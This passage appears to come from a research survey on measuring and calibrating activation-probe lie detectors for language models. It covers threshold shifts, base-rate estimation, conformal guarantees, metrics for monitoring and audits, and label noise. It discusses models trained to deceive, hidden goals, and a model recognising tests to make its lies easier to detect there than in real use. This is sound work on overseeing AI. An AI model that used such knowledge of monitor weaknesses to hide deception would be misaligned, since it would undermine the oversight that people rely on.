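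Moving the threshold can't fix a probe that no longer tends to score positive examples higher than negative ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes on two models had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, on one new type of lie, in which the model abandons its usual answer because of harmful intent in the prompt.

### Recentring with unlabelled examples

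The simplest correction, recentring, moves the threshold by the change in the mean score:

new threshold = old threshold + mean target score − mean source score

In the running example, the mean score is 1 on the source data and 2.5 on the target data, where half the examples are lies. The threshold therefore moves from 1 to 2.5, the best threshold for the target data, and balanced accuracy rises from 0.65 back to 0.84.

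But the mean score also depends on how common lies are. If only 10% of the target examples are lies, the mean is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.7. The threshold then lands at 1.7 instead of 2.5, and the probe flags about 42% of honest examples. If the distance between the class means hasn't changed,

error in the threshold = distance between class means × (target base rate − source base rate)

which is 2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.8 here. A user who knows both base rates can subtract this error. A user who doesn't may spoil a threshold that was already right. If the scores had not moved at all and only the base rate had fallen to 10%, recentring would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.2 and raise the false-positive rate from 16% to 42%.

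When lies are rare, nearly all target examples are honest, so it makes more sense to compare the target mean with the mean of the honest source examples, which is 0. The table shows both versions on the shifted target data.

| Share of lies in target | Threshold, using mean of all source examples | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Threshold, using mean of honest source examples | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
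|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 16% | 0.84 | 3.5 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 42% | 0.77 | 2.7 | 12% | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 50% | 0.74 | 2.5 | 16% | 0.84 |

The user can't calculate these error rates without labels, but can check whether the probe flags an implausible share of replies. At a threshold of 1.7, the probe flags 47% of all replies when 10% are lies, so a user who expects few lies has reason to suspect the threshold.

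### Standardising is a form of recentring

Many researchers standardise activations before applying a probe, by subtracting the mean of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose they subtract the target mean μₜ where the probe was trained with the source mean μₛ. Every score then changes by

w·(x − μₜ) − w·(x − μₛ) = −w·(μₜ − μₛ)

which is the change in the mean score with its sign reversed. Lowering all the scores by this amount has the same effect as raising the threshold by it, so this is recentring, and it has the same weakness when the base rate changes. Dividing by the target standard deviations does more, because it changes the relative weight of each entry and can therefore alter the ranking.

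Standardising the final scores causes a further problem for strict thresholds. The standard deviation of all the scores together is 1.41 on the balanced source data but 1.17 on shifted target data with 10% lies, because fewer lies widen the distribution less. After standardising, a threshold set for 1% false alarms on the source data would flag about 10% of honest target examples.

A paper should therefore state which data the means and standard deviations came from. Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset separately, as did Burns and colleagues. *Have I Seen Enough?* kept the means and standard deviations from the source data, so its results include any drop in performance caused by a shift in the scores.

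EleutherAI, the research group behind the "quirky" models, drew this distinction explicitly in a follow-up on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The task was to detect when the model was answering in Bob's unreliable way instead of Alice's. "Online" detectors learned from trusted examples and then judged each test example by itself, while "offline" detectors could also use the whole unlabelled test set. The best average AUROC was 0.87 online and 0.94 offline.

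The two detectors also used different scoring rules, so that difference doesn't measure the value of target statistics alone. The online detector measured how far an example was from the trusted examples, while the offline one also used the direction in which the test data varied most. The test suited offline detectors too, because it contained many examples of a single kind of anomaly. EleutherAI notes that the offline task may be no easier than the online one when each anomaly is different.

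### Estimating a new base rate without labels

If only the base rate has changed, a user can estimate it from unlabelled target examples and then correct the probabilities with the formula given earlier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proposed a method that, for two classes, starts from the share of target examples that the probe flags:

share flagged = π′ · TPR + (1 − π′) · FPR

The user measures TPR and FPR on source data and solves for the new base rate:

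π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the probe has a true-positive rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the source data at a threshold of 1. If each class's score distribution stays the same and 10% of the target examples are lies, the probe flags 22.7% of all target examples, and the formula correctly estimates the share of lies as 10%.

An older method, from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), uses the probabilities instead of the verdicts. It takes the source base rate as its first estimate of the new base rate. It then corrects every target probability for the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate barely changes.

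Both methods assume that lies and honest examples each have the same distribution of scores as before. If those distributions have shifted, the methods treat the shift as a change in the proportion of lies. In the shifted target data with 10% lies, the probe flags 72% of examples at the old threshold, so the first formula estimates that 82% are lies. Correcting the probabilities for that base rate lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.2, although it should have gone up, and the probe then flags 90% of honest examples. On the balanced target data, the estimate is slightly above 100%, which is clearly wrong, but someone might not notice the error in a possible value such as 82%.

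Afrin and Shihab tested the method of Saerens and colleagues on language models that judge whether an answer is correct. These models stated their confidence as a number, so they are not probes, but correcting their scores on new data is the same problem. In simulations where only the base rate changed, the method reduced the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true base rates would have reduced it to 0.173. On real transfers between tasks, such as from mathematics to summarisation, the method made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases, evidently because the tasks differed in more than their base rates.

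They also tested importance weighting, which fits the correction to source examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the target data. This works if similar inputs have the same chance of being correct in both datasets and the datasets overlap. In a simulation designed to require weighting, it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It changed nothing on the real transfers because the datasets hardly overlapped. A simple classifier could tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly, and no source examples were similar enough to the target data to receive extra weight.

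No method based on unlabelled target data can work in every case. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a scenario in which all target examples look identical and either 25% or 75% of them are positive. Any method must give the same probability in both versions, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

The running example comes close to this situation. Shifted data with 10% lies and unshifted data with 85% lies both have a mean score of 1.7, with standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.23 respectively. A user who sees only the scores would need a large sample to tell the two datasets apart, even though they need very different thresholds.

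### Using known honest examples

If the user has a set of target examples known to be honest, they don't need to guess the base rate. They can move the threshold by the change in the honest mean. In the running example that change is 1.5, which puts the threshold at 2.5 regardless of how many lies there are. With only 25 honest examples, far fewer than a 1% threshold requires, the standard error of the new threshold is about 0.2, and an error of that size lowers balanced accuracy by less than 0.01.

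The shift method assumes that the lies' scores have moved by the same amount as the honest examples' scores, which the user cannot check with honest examples alone. In the overlapping target described earlier, only the lies' scores have moved. The user would therefore keep the threshold at 1 and see the expected false alarm rate, even though detection had fallen from 84% to 31%. The user would need some labelled lies to discover this drop.

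### Thresholds with guarantees

The rule for setting a threshold by counting places among n + 1 honest scores comes from conformal prediction. It guarantees that the FPR is at most the chosen limit on average, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee requires the new honest examples to be exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, meaning that every order of the combined examples is equally likely. Random halves of one dataset satisfy this, but honest examples from the source and target data generally don't. If target scores are higher, new examples are more likely to rank near the top, and the average FPR can exceed the limit.

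Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, can limit missed detections as well as false alarms. The user chooses a maximum FPR, a minimum TPR and an acceptable risk of error, such as 10%. The method tests each candidate threshold and keeps it only if the labelled examples rule out a violation of either limit.

Suppose the limit on the FPR is 10% and a candidate threshold flags 12 of 200 honest examples. If its true FPR were 10%, it would flag 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the candidate passes. A candidate that flags 16 has a measured FPR of only 8%, but it fails because a threshold with a true FPR of 10% would flag 16 or fewer about 21% of the time. Testing many candidates requires a stricter standard for each. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. On the source data of the running example, it should return none if we require 95% detection at a 5% FPR,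 because the probe catches only 64% of lies at that FPR.

The Learn-then-Test guarantee holds with the chosen confidence for the particular threshold returned, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over many possible samples. But like the conformal method, Learn-then-Test needs exchangeable data, and it needs labelled examples of both classes.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on robots. Their probe, a small recurrent network, uses the activations of a model that controls a robot to predict whether the robot is about to fail at its task. A false alarm is an alarm during a successful attempt, and a detection counts only if it comes no later than the failure. They ran 14 tests in simulation, each with some tasks held out, and tried several pairs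 of limits with a 10% risk of error.

| Share of runs in which the limit held | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, false alarms | 100% | 40–86% |
| Learn-then-Test, early detection | 100% | 57–90% |
| Conformal threshold, false alarms | 57–71% | at most 21% |

The ranges cover different limits. Learn-then-Test did better on unseen tasks, but its percentages include only the runs in which it returned a threshold. It returned none in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the limit, whereas the conformal method always returned one. For example, six successes in seven runs would give the figure of 86%. Six of all 14 runs is still more than the conformal method's three of 14 (21%).

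The conformal limit holds only on average, so individual runs will often exceed it, and the results on familiar tasks are less of a failure than they appear. Podolinsky and colleagues think such thresholds give a false sense of safety, which is fair if users take the average as a guarantee for their own detector. Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks, and the researchers describe their results there as trends.

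### Using a few labels of both classes

With eight lies and eight honest examples from the target data, a user can set the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. In the running example, the threshold's standard error is 0.25 and balanced accuracy averages 0.83, close to the maximum of 0.84. This method assumes that the two classes have similar spreads, and the user can check the new threshold on a second set of labeled examples.

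Finding eight lies may be the hard part, because a random sample may contain few or none. Labelling only the highest-scoring replies finds lies faster, but it misses low-scoring lies and so overestimates the mean score for lies.

A user with few labels can correct the probabilities by keeping the old slope and fitting only an offset, which is a restricted form of Platt scaling. On the balanced target data, the right offset is −3 on the log-odds scale. On a random sample with 10% lies, it is about −5.2 because it also corrects for the lower base rate. With that offset, a lie becomes more likely than not at a score of 3.6. At this threshold, the probe flags 2% of honest examples and catches 46% of lies. This threshold maximizes accuracy, but a lower one is better for a user who considers missed lies worse than false alarms.

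*Have I Seen Enough?* tested this kind of repair on its probe for video models, where a high score means "ready" to answer. The researchers applied the probe unchanged to an external benchmark with 42 new videos. Its AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the benchmark. At the old threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 99.3% of cases as "ready", although only 13.1% were. Its accuracy was 0.138 at that threshold and 0.868 at the best threshold for the benchmark. Its ECE was 0.81.

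The average stated probability was 0.94, and subtracting the true share of ready cases, 0.13, gives exactly the ECE. The errors in the bins therefore all had the same sign, so the probe overstated readiness in every bin. The change in base rate explains only part of this. In the source data 68.8% of cases were ready, and correcting a probability of 94% for the fall to 13.1% would still leave it at about 51%, so the scores themselves had probably shifted too.

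The researchers then used labels from eight target videos to choose a new threshold and tested it on the other videos. They repeated this 200 times with different selections of videos. The table shows plain accuracy on the benchmark and three other tests.

| | Share ready | Old threshold | Offset fitted on eight videos | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External benchmark (OVO-Bench) | 13% | 0.138 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
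| Fine-grained Action | 27% | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| NExT-GQA | 20% | 0.674 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| ActivityNet | 19% | 0.472 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

The repair raises accuracy a lot, but only to the level of always answering "not ready". The paper acknowledges this and concludes that the labels remove the danger of a probe that approves almost everything, but add no skill that plain accuracy can measure. Another rule, which chose the threshold that maximised TPR − FPR on the same eight videos, reached an accuracy of only 0.696 on the external benchmark. The lower accuracy doesn't make it a worse repair, because maximising TPR − FPR maximises balanced accuracy rather than plain accuracy.

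The external benchmark has about 93 scored cases per video, so eight videos supply roughly 750 labels, although cases from the same video resemble each other. On five balanced test sets, the old threshold already gave accuracy within 0.01 of the best, and choosing a new one with eight videos made accuracy slightly worse.

*Have I Seen Enough?* gives reasons why correction without labels would fail here but doesn't test it. Temperature scaling can't change any classification made at a threshold of 0.5, and with 99.3% of cases flagged, the estimated base rate would be close to or above 100%.

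Afrin and Shihab tested how well 16 individual labels can correct a judge's probabilities. The table covers 448 transfers between eight tasks, with eight small judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the uncorrected probabilities.

| Correction | Labels used | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from source | −0.147 | 13% |
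| Platt scaling | 24 from source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from target | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from target | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling on source data did badly because its offset reflects how often answers were correct on the source task. In 20% of the fits, the slope was almost zero, so the corrected probability was close to the source task's success rate for every answer. If 10% of answers are correct on the source task and 70% on the target task, a constant forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.57 on the target task, far worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50%.

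Temperature scaling only pulls probabilities towards 50%, which helps judges as overconfident as these. Their uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.414. The best correction in the table lowered it only to about 0.243, barely better than always stating 50%. The judges' AUROC averaged 0.61, so their probabilities contained little useful information for any correction to bring out.

With four stronger judges, the uncorrected score was 0.299. Platt scaling lowered it by 0.118 when fitted on 16 target labels but raised it by 0.018 when fitted on source labels. So a correction fitted on a different task can make fairly good probabilities worse.

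With 16 labels, fitting the correction is a better use of them than checking whether it is necessary (for example, by comparing accuracy on the source and target tasks). Afrin and Shihab found that the gap in accuracy between the two tasks only weakly predicted the effect of source-fitted Platt scaling (the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero). They also derived a test that uses the gap to prove that a correction has failed, but in simulations it detected only 13% of the failures, even with 1,024 target labels.

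### Retraining with more labels

With hundreds of labelled target examples, a user can refit the whole map from scores to probabilities, or retrain the probe to improve its ranking as well. The user should reserve some of the labels for testing.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured the gain from retraining. Their probes use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on other collections, including medical records and dialogues. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target collection, half of them high-stakes, raised the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best language model they had prompted to do the same task.

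The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 target examples, so a user who retrains should usually keep the source data. But these gains are in AUROC, which doesn't show whether the old threshold or the probabilities became more accurate.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases where the probe was uncertain to a slower language model. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, they selected the cases with scores nearest the median instead of those with probabilities near 50%.

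The median is another statistic of the unlabelled target data, and it works here because half of the test examples were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, the median would be the score of a typical harmless conversation, and the language model would be used on cases that the probe could already classify. In the running example with one lie in a thousand, the median is about 1.5, while the score at which the two classes are equally hard to tell apart is 2.5.

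## Choosing the metric for the way a lie detector will be used

The right metric for a lie detector depends on how its scores will be used. Someone might use them to block a reply, choose which transcripts to read, or vouch for a model's honesty, and the same probe can be good enough for one of these uses but useless for another.

### Flagging replies as they appear

A monitor that checks live replies must either flag each one for review or let it pass. Let p be the probability that a reply is a lie, C_FP the cost of a needless review and C_FN the cost of a missed lie. Flagging the reply has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and letting it pass has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

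p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a lie is 50 times as bad as reviewing an honest reply, the monitor should flag any reply whose probability of being a lie is above 1/51, or about 2%. This means flagging many replies that are very probably honest.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule and warned that people often measure the costs from inconsistent baselines. A review takes the same time whether or not the reply is a lie. If a missed lie is as bad as two reviews, catching it saves the equivalent of only one review, so C_FN is 1 and the threshold is 50%, not 33%. At a ratio of 50 to 1, the correction barely changes the threshold.

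The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, though they don't have to be perfect for each reply. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that this cut is the best possible strategy for someone who sees only a calibrated score. But suppose a probe is overconfident and doubles all the log-odds. A reply with a true probability of 5% then gets 0.3% and passes, although it should be flagged. Applying the 2% cut to these probabilities is the same as applying a cut of about 12% to the true ones. If the two errors were equally bad, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because the cut would be at 50%, which doesn't change when the log-odds are doubled.

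The base rate matters even more. Suppose a company's assistant writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and the probe from the running example scores them. The table measures the harm from errors in needless reviews, and each missed lie counts as 50 of them.

| Score threshold | Honest replies flagged | Lies missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| −0.96 (2% cut, assuming half are lies) | 83,000 | 0.2 | 83,000 |
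| 2.50 (2% cut, correct base rate) | 625 | 69 | 4,100 |
| 2.50, after scores rise by 1.5 | 15,900 | 16 | 16,700 |
| 4.00, after scores rise by 1.5 | 625 | 69 | 4,100 |

With the wrong base rate, the monitor costs over 16 times as much as having no monitor. The shift in scores also makes the monitor worse than having none, although it catches more lies. Even without either problem, the probe saves less than a fifth of the cost of having no monitor.

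*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a user needs accurate probabilities only near the decision threshold if the base rate and the weight given to each kind of error stay fixed. For replies that score well above or below the threshold, correct ranking is enough. Calibration over the whole range becomes useful when the base rate or the weights change, because the user can then work out where the threshold should go.

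Someone who doesn't trust a detector's probabilities can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities. When lies are rare, this method needs a large labelled sample, because in a small one a handful of lies would determine the result.

In every case, the main figures to report are the TPR and, as explained earlier, the FPR actually measured on honest target replies.

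### Labelling training data

When developers use a lie detector during training, missed lies can be the main danger, because training may reward them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests such a scheme with simulated labellers. If the probe misses a lie, a cheap labeller compares the deceptive response with a truthful one and prefers the lie about 73% of the time. If the probe flags the lie, an expensive labeller scores it instead, and the chance that the lie wins falls to about 12%.

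The researchers therefore fixed the TPR first and treated the FPR as a measure of extra work, since every false alarm takes up the expensive labeller's time. With the TPR set to 99%, 34% of replies from a model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected after training, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion.

The probes had AUROCs above 0.98 when they were trained on the same kind of data that the developers used to train the model. They did much worse when they were trained on text by other models but the model was trained on its own responses. In that case, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter model flagged more than half of the truthful responses when its threshold was set for a high true positive rate.

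How much a false alarm matters depends on how flagged responses are treated. One variant in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* drops the expensive labeller and gives every flagged response a low reward. This did not increase deception even when the FPR was roughly 50%. This may be because, under the reward formula, the truthful response wins about 69% of comparisons if the probe flags nearly all lies and, independently, half of the truthful responses. Without a detector, it would win 27%.

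### Reading the most suspicious transcripts first

A reviewer with time for k transcripts will read the k with the highest scores. The natural metric is precision among the top k, the share of those transcripts that contain lies. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that the cost rule's threshold depends only on the costs, so the rule doesn't account for the reviewer's time.

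In the running example, the 100 highest-scoring replies out of the same 100,000 include about 13 of the 100 lies. A random selection of 100 replies would include 0.1 on average. If the reviewer reads the top 1,000 replies instead, these include 37 lies, so the share of lies found rises from about 13% to 37%, while precision falls from about 13% to 3.7%.

These numbers can differ greatly between probes with the same AUROC. Of the two other probes with an AUROC of 0.92 described earlier, the one with less spread in its scores for lies would find about 0.1 lies among its 100 highest-scoring transcripts, and the one with more spread would find about 48.

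The queue, like a pooled AUROC, changes if the scores of only some transcripts shift. If half of the transcripts come from a source whose scores are 1.5 higher, about 99 of the top 100 will come from that source, and the reviewer will find between nine and ten lies instead of 13.

Calibrated probabilities are still useful for deciding how many transcripts to review. In the running example, the hundredth transcript has about a 6.6% chance of containing a lie. If missing a lie is as bad as 50 needless reviews, it is worth reading on until the chance drops to 2%, which happens after about 650 transcripts.

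### Judging a single claim in an audit

An auditor may want to know whether one statement, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, is a lie. The auditor then needs the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the detector's result multiplies the odds of a lie. Unlike a calibrated probability, which already includes a base rate, the likelihood ratio lets the auditor supply a prior suited to the case.

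In the running example, a score of 2 on the source data has a likelihood ratio of e² ≈ 7.4 in favour of a lie. After the shift, the same score has a ratio of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which is evidence of honesty. When a monitor handles thousands of replies, an excess of flags can reveal the problem, but an auditor with one score has no such warning.

The strength of evidence an auditor needs depends on what they want to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G" with at least 95% probability.

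Moderate evidence is enough for the weak hope. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a suspicion from 10% to 25%, which may justify a closer look. Even asking the model directly can provide this much evidence. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of questions. At a false-confession rate of 20%, a confession has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, which it reaches only if models with the behaviour always confess.

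The most direct way to test the weak hope is to compare how many hidden behaviours auditors find with and without the detector. AUROC alone doesn't measure this. A detector with a high AUROC adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the auditors' other tools, and one with a lower AUROC may be more useful if its mistakes are different.

The strong hope requires a very low rate of missed lies. Suppose the auditor starts at even odds and the detector does not flag the model's denial. The odds that the denial is honest are then

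(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)

and must be at least 19 to 1 for a 95% probability. If the FPR is 1%, the TPR must be at least 94.8%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a detector meets this standard. Cooney and colleagues report 0.91 for their best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, a large open model, and consider it insufficient. If both error rates were 9%, an unflagged denial would be honest with a probability of 91%. If the FPR were 1% and the TPR 83%, which gives the same balanced accuracy, the probability would be only 85%, although a flagged denial would be a lie with a probability of almost 99%.

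Asking the same model many questions doesn't necessarily help. If two results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, but a detector that misses one kind of lie will probably miss it every time. The number of separate models in the test is therefore as important as the number of questions. Even if a detector caught all 13 of the Institute's fine-tuned models lying, and these were a random sample of deceptive models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of deceptive models it would miss would be about 21%.

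Researchers can test the strong hope only on models whose lies are detectable in some way, because they must show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, and showing this is itself a form of lie detection. The tested models are therefore not a random sample. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model might recognise a test and make its lies easier to detect there than in real use. A narrow confidence interval can't correct either problem, because both concern the choice of test data.

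### Comparing answers to the same question

For users who only need to know which of two answers to a question is better, the metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher lie score. Comparing the two scores cancels out the probe's bias and any offset they share, as it does for the contrast pairs in contrast-consistent search. Pairwise accuracy would therefore stay at 100% with the offset that lowered the AUROC of a perfect ranking to 0.75 when two datasets were pooled.

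*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition of knowledge on this metric. Under this definition, a model knows a fact, relative to a given way of scoring answers, to the extent that correct answers score higher than plausible incorrect ones. The direction is the reverse of a lie detector's because the scores measure correctness. Apart from the treatment of ties, the measure is an AUROC computed separately for each question and then averaged.

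In one study, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. A linear probe on the models' activations ranked the answers better than the models' output probabilities did. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

High pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe will pick the right answer from a long list. In the running example, pairwise accuracy is 92%, but with one right answer and nine wrong ones, all scored independently, the right answer has the lowest lie score only about 67% of the time. Users who choose among many answers should measure how often the probe picks a right one. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the model's default answer.

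Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either is right. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so no ranking of them could have picked out a correct one. A user who wants to be able to reject both answers needs a threshold or a probability, and then the offset shared by the two scores no longer cancels.

### Showing users a confidence

If an application shows users the probability that an answer is correct, calibration is the main requirement, and it should hold for each kind of question. Suppose half of the answers labelled 80% are about cities, where 95% are correct, and half are about medicine, where 65% are correct. The 80% figure is right overall, but it gives people who ask about medicine too much confidence in the answers.

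If an application can decline to answer, its evaluation should also include a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered. This curve depends only on how the probe ranks answers, so if a calibrated probe can't tell good answers from bad ones, the error rate won't fall as the application answers fewer questions. Calibration determines whether a rule such as "answer only above 80%" gives the error rate the developer expected.

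### Asking whether a model represents truth

*Beyond Liars' Bench* prefers AUROC because a researcher who wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish truth from lies doesn't need a working threshold. Papers on deployment give more weight to limiting false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious instructions, reports both AUROC and the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and blocking too many of them can make a safeguard unusable. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector's overall AUROC could stay fairly stable while its detection rate for one attack family ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which stored examples it used for comparison.

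These positions are compatible as long as each is applied only to its own paper's question. But a researcher can use AUROC to answer the question about representation only by also training a probe on the target data. On one set of lies in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, where a model denies having dangerous knowledge, almost all the transferred probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of that set reached 0.94 or 0.95 on the other half, depending on the layer, so the information was in the activations but the transferred probes used the wrong direction.

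The probes in that comparison also differed in where they read activations. The probe trained on the target set read them after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, while most of the others averaged them over the response itself. One transferred probe also read the follow-up activations, but its AUROCs were 0.42 and 0.12, so this difference does not explain the whole gap.

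An AUROC of 0.95 also does not prove that the model represents lying as such. In this dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge it has, so a probe could do well by recognising denials. The researcher would need honest denials as a control.

The study's recall figures show why even a paper about representations should report false alarms if it reports detections. On a set in which models pretend to have a false identity, a difference-of-means probe had a recall of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.44. Since the ROC curve stays at or above 0.90 to the right of that point,

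AUROC ≥ 0.90 · (1 − FPR)

and the FPR must have been at least 51%. The probe caught most of the lies by flagging at least half of the honest replies too.

### Wrong labels limit every metric

All of these metrics are calculated as if the test labels were correct. Suppose 10% of the examples labelled as lies are really honest, 10% of those labelled honest are really lies, and the errors are random. A perfect detector then scores a random pair, with one example from each labelled group. Both labels are right with probability 0.81, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.18 exactly one label is wrong, so both examples belong to the same true class and the ranking matches the labels half the time. With probability 0.01 both labels are wrong and the pair counts as an error. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

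In general, if α is the share of labelled lies that are really honest and β the share of labelled honest examples that are really lies,

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β) · (true AUROC − ½)

The same formula holds for balanced accuracy. As long as α + β is below 1, random errors shrink the difference between two probes but don't reverse it. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) also shows that a developer can optimise AUROC and balanced error without knowing the rates of label error.

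Label errors distort results much more at strict thresholds. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a tenth of the examples labeled honest are lies, and a perfect detector scores them as high as the other lies. To bring the measured FPR down to 1%, the researcher must set the threshold so high that only a tenth of the lies exceed it. The measured TPR is then about 9%, even though the detector makes no mistakes. Calibration also looks worse than it is, because only 90% of the labels agree when the detector correctly assigns a probability of 100%.

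The error rates α and β are the shares of each labelled group that are mislabelled, as in the noise model in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020). They can be very different from the share of all labels that are wrong. If one reply in a thousand is a lie and a labeller gets a random 1% of all labels wrong, about 91% of the replies labelled as lies are actually honest. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.55 when measured against these labels.

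Real labels can be bad enough for this to matter. Cooney and colleagues audited a set from Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors. In this set, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. A reply counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under neutral prompts but incorrectly when the prompt reveals a harmful purpose.

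The researchers first checked WMDP with a language model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong official answer, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks suggested that roughly a third of the benchmark might be mislabelled. For Llama 3.3 70B's replies, the same checking model disagreed with 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lie labels.

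If every disputed label were wrong and the errors were random, a perfect detector's AUROC would be only about 0.77. That is probably too pessimistic, because the checking model makes mistakes and a wrong official answer doesn't always make the lie label wrong. A model that changes its usual answer under pressure may still be contradicting what it believes. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much the errors affect results. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, even the probe trained on the target data reached only 0.75 to 0.82 on that paper's version of this set, compared with 1.00 on two others. The lower scores could reflect label errors, but they are for another model, and the lies may simply be harder to detect.

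An independently produced version of the same test had better labels. The audit found only one label that looked outright wrong, and the researchers disagreed with the checking model about it. Another 15 questions were potentially ambiguous.

Labels can also be wrong about what a model believes even when they are right about the facts. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. By Cooney and colleagues' definition, these models may not be lying. If none of the supposed lies were real, α would be 1 and a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.5. A poor result on such a model could therefore mean either that the detector failed or that the model was not lying.

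### What to report for each use

For all these uses, a paper should also state who labelled the test data, how they established what the model believed, and how many labels were disputed in a second check.

| Use | Main metric | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging live replies | TPR at the FPR measured on honest target replies | Precision at the expected base rate; total cost |
| Labelling training data | FPR at the required TPR | Undetected deception after training |
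| Fixed review budget | Precision among the top k | Probability of a lie in the last transcript read |
| Audit, weak hope | Hidden behaviours found with and without the detector | Likelihood ratio; errors shared with other tools |
| Audit, strong hope | Likelihood ratio of an unflagged denial, with its interval | Miss rate on new kinds of lie; number of separate models |
| Comparing answers to one question | Pairwise accuracy within each question | How often the best-scoring answer is right |
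| Showing users a confidence | Calibration for each kind of question | Error rate against share answered |
| Studying representations | AUROC for each dataset, with the source sign | AUROC of a probe trained on the target data |
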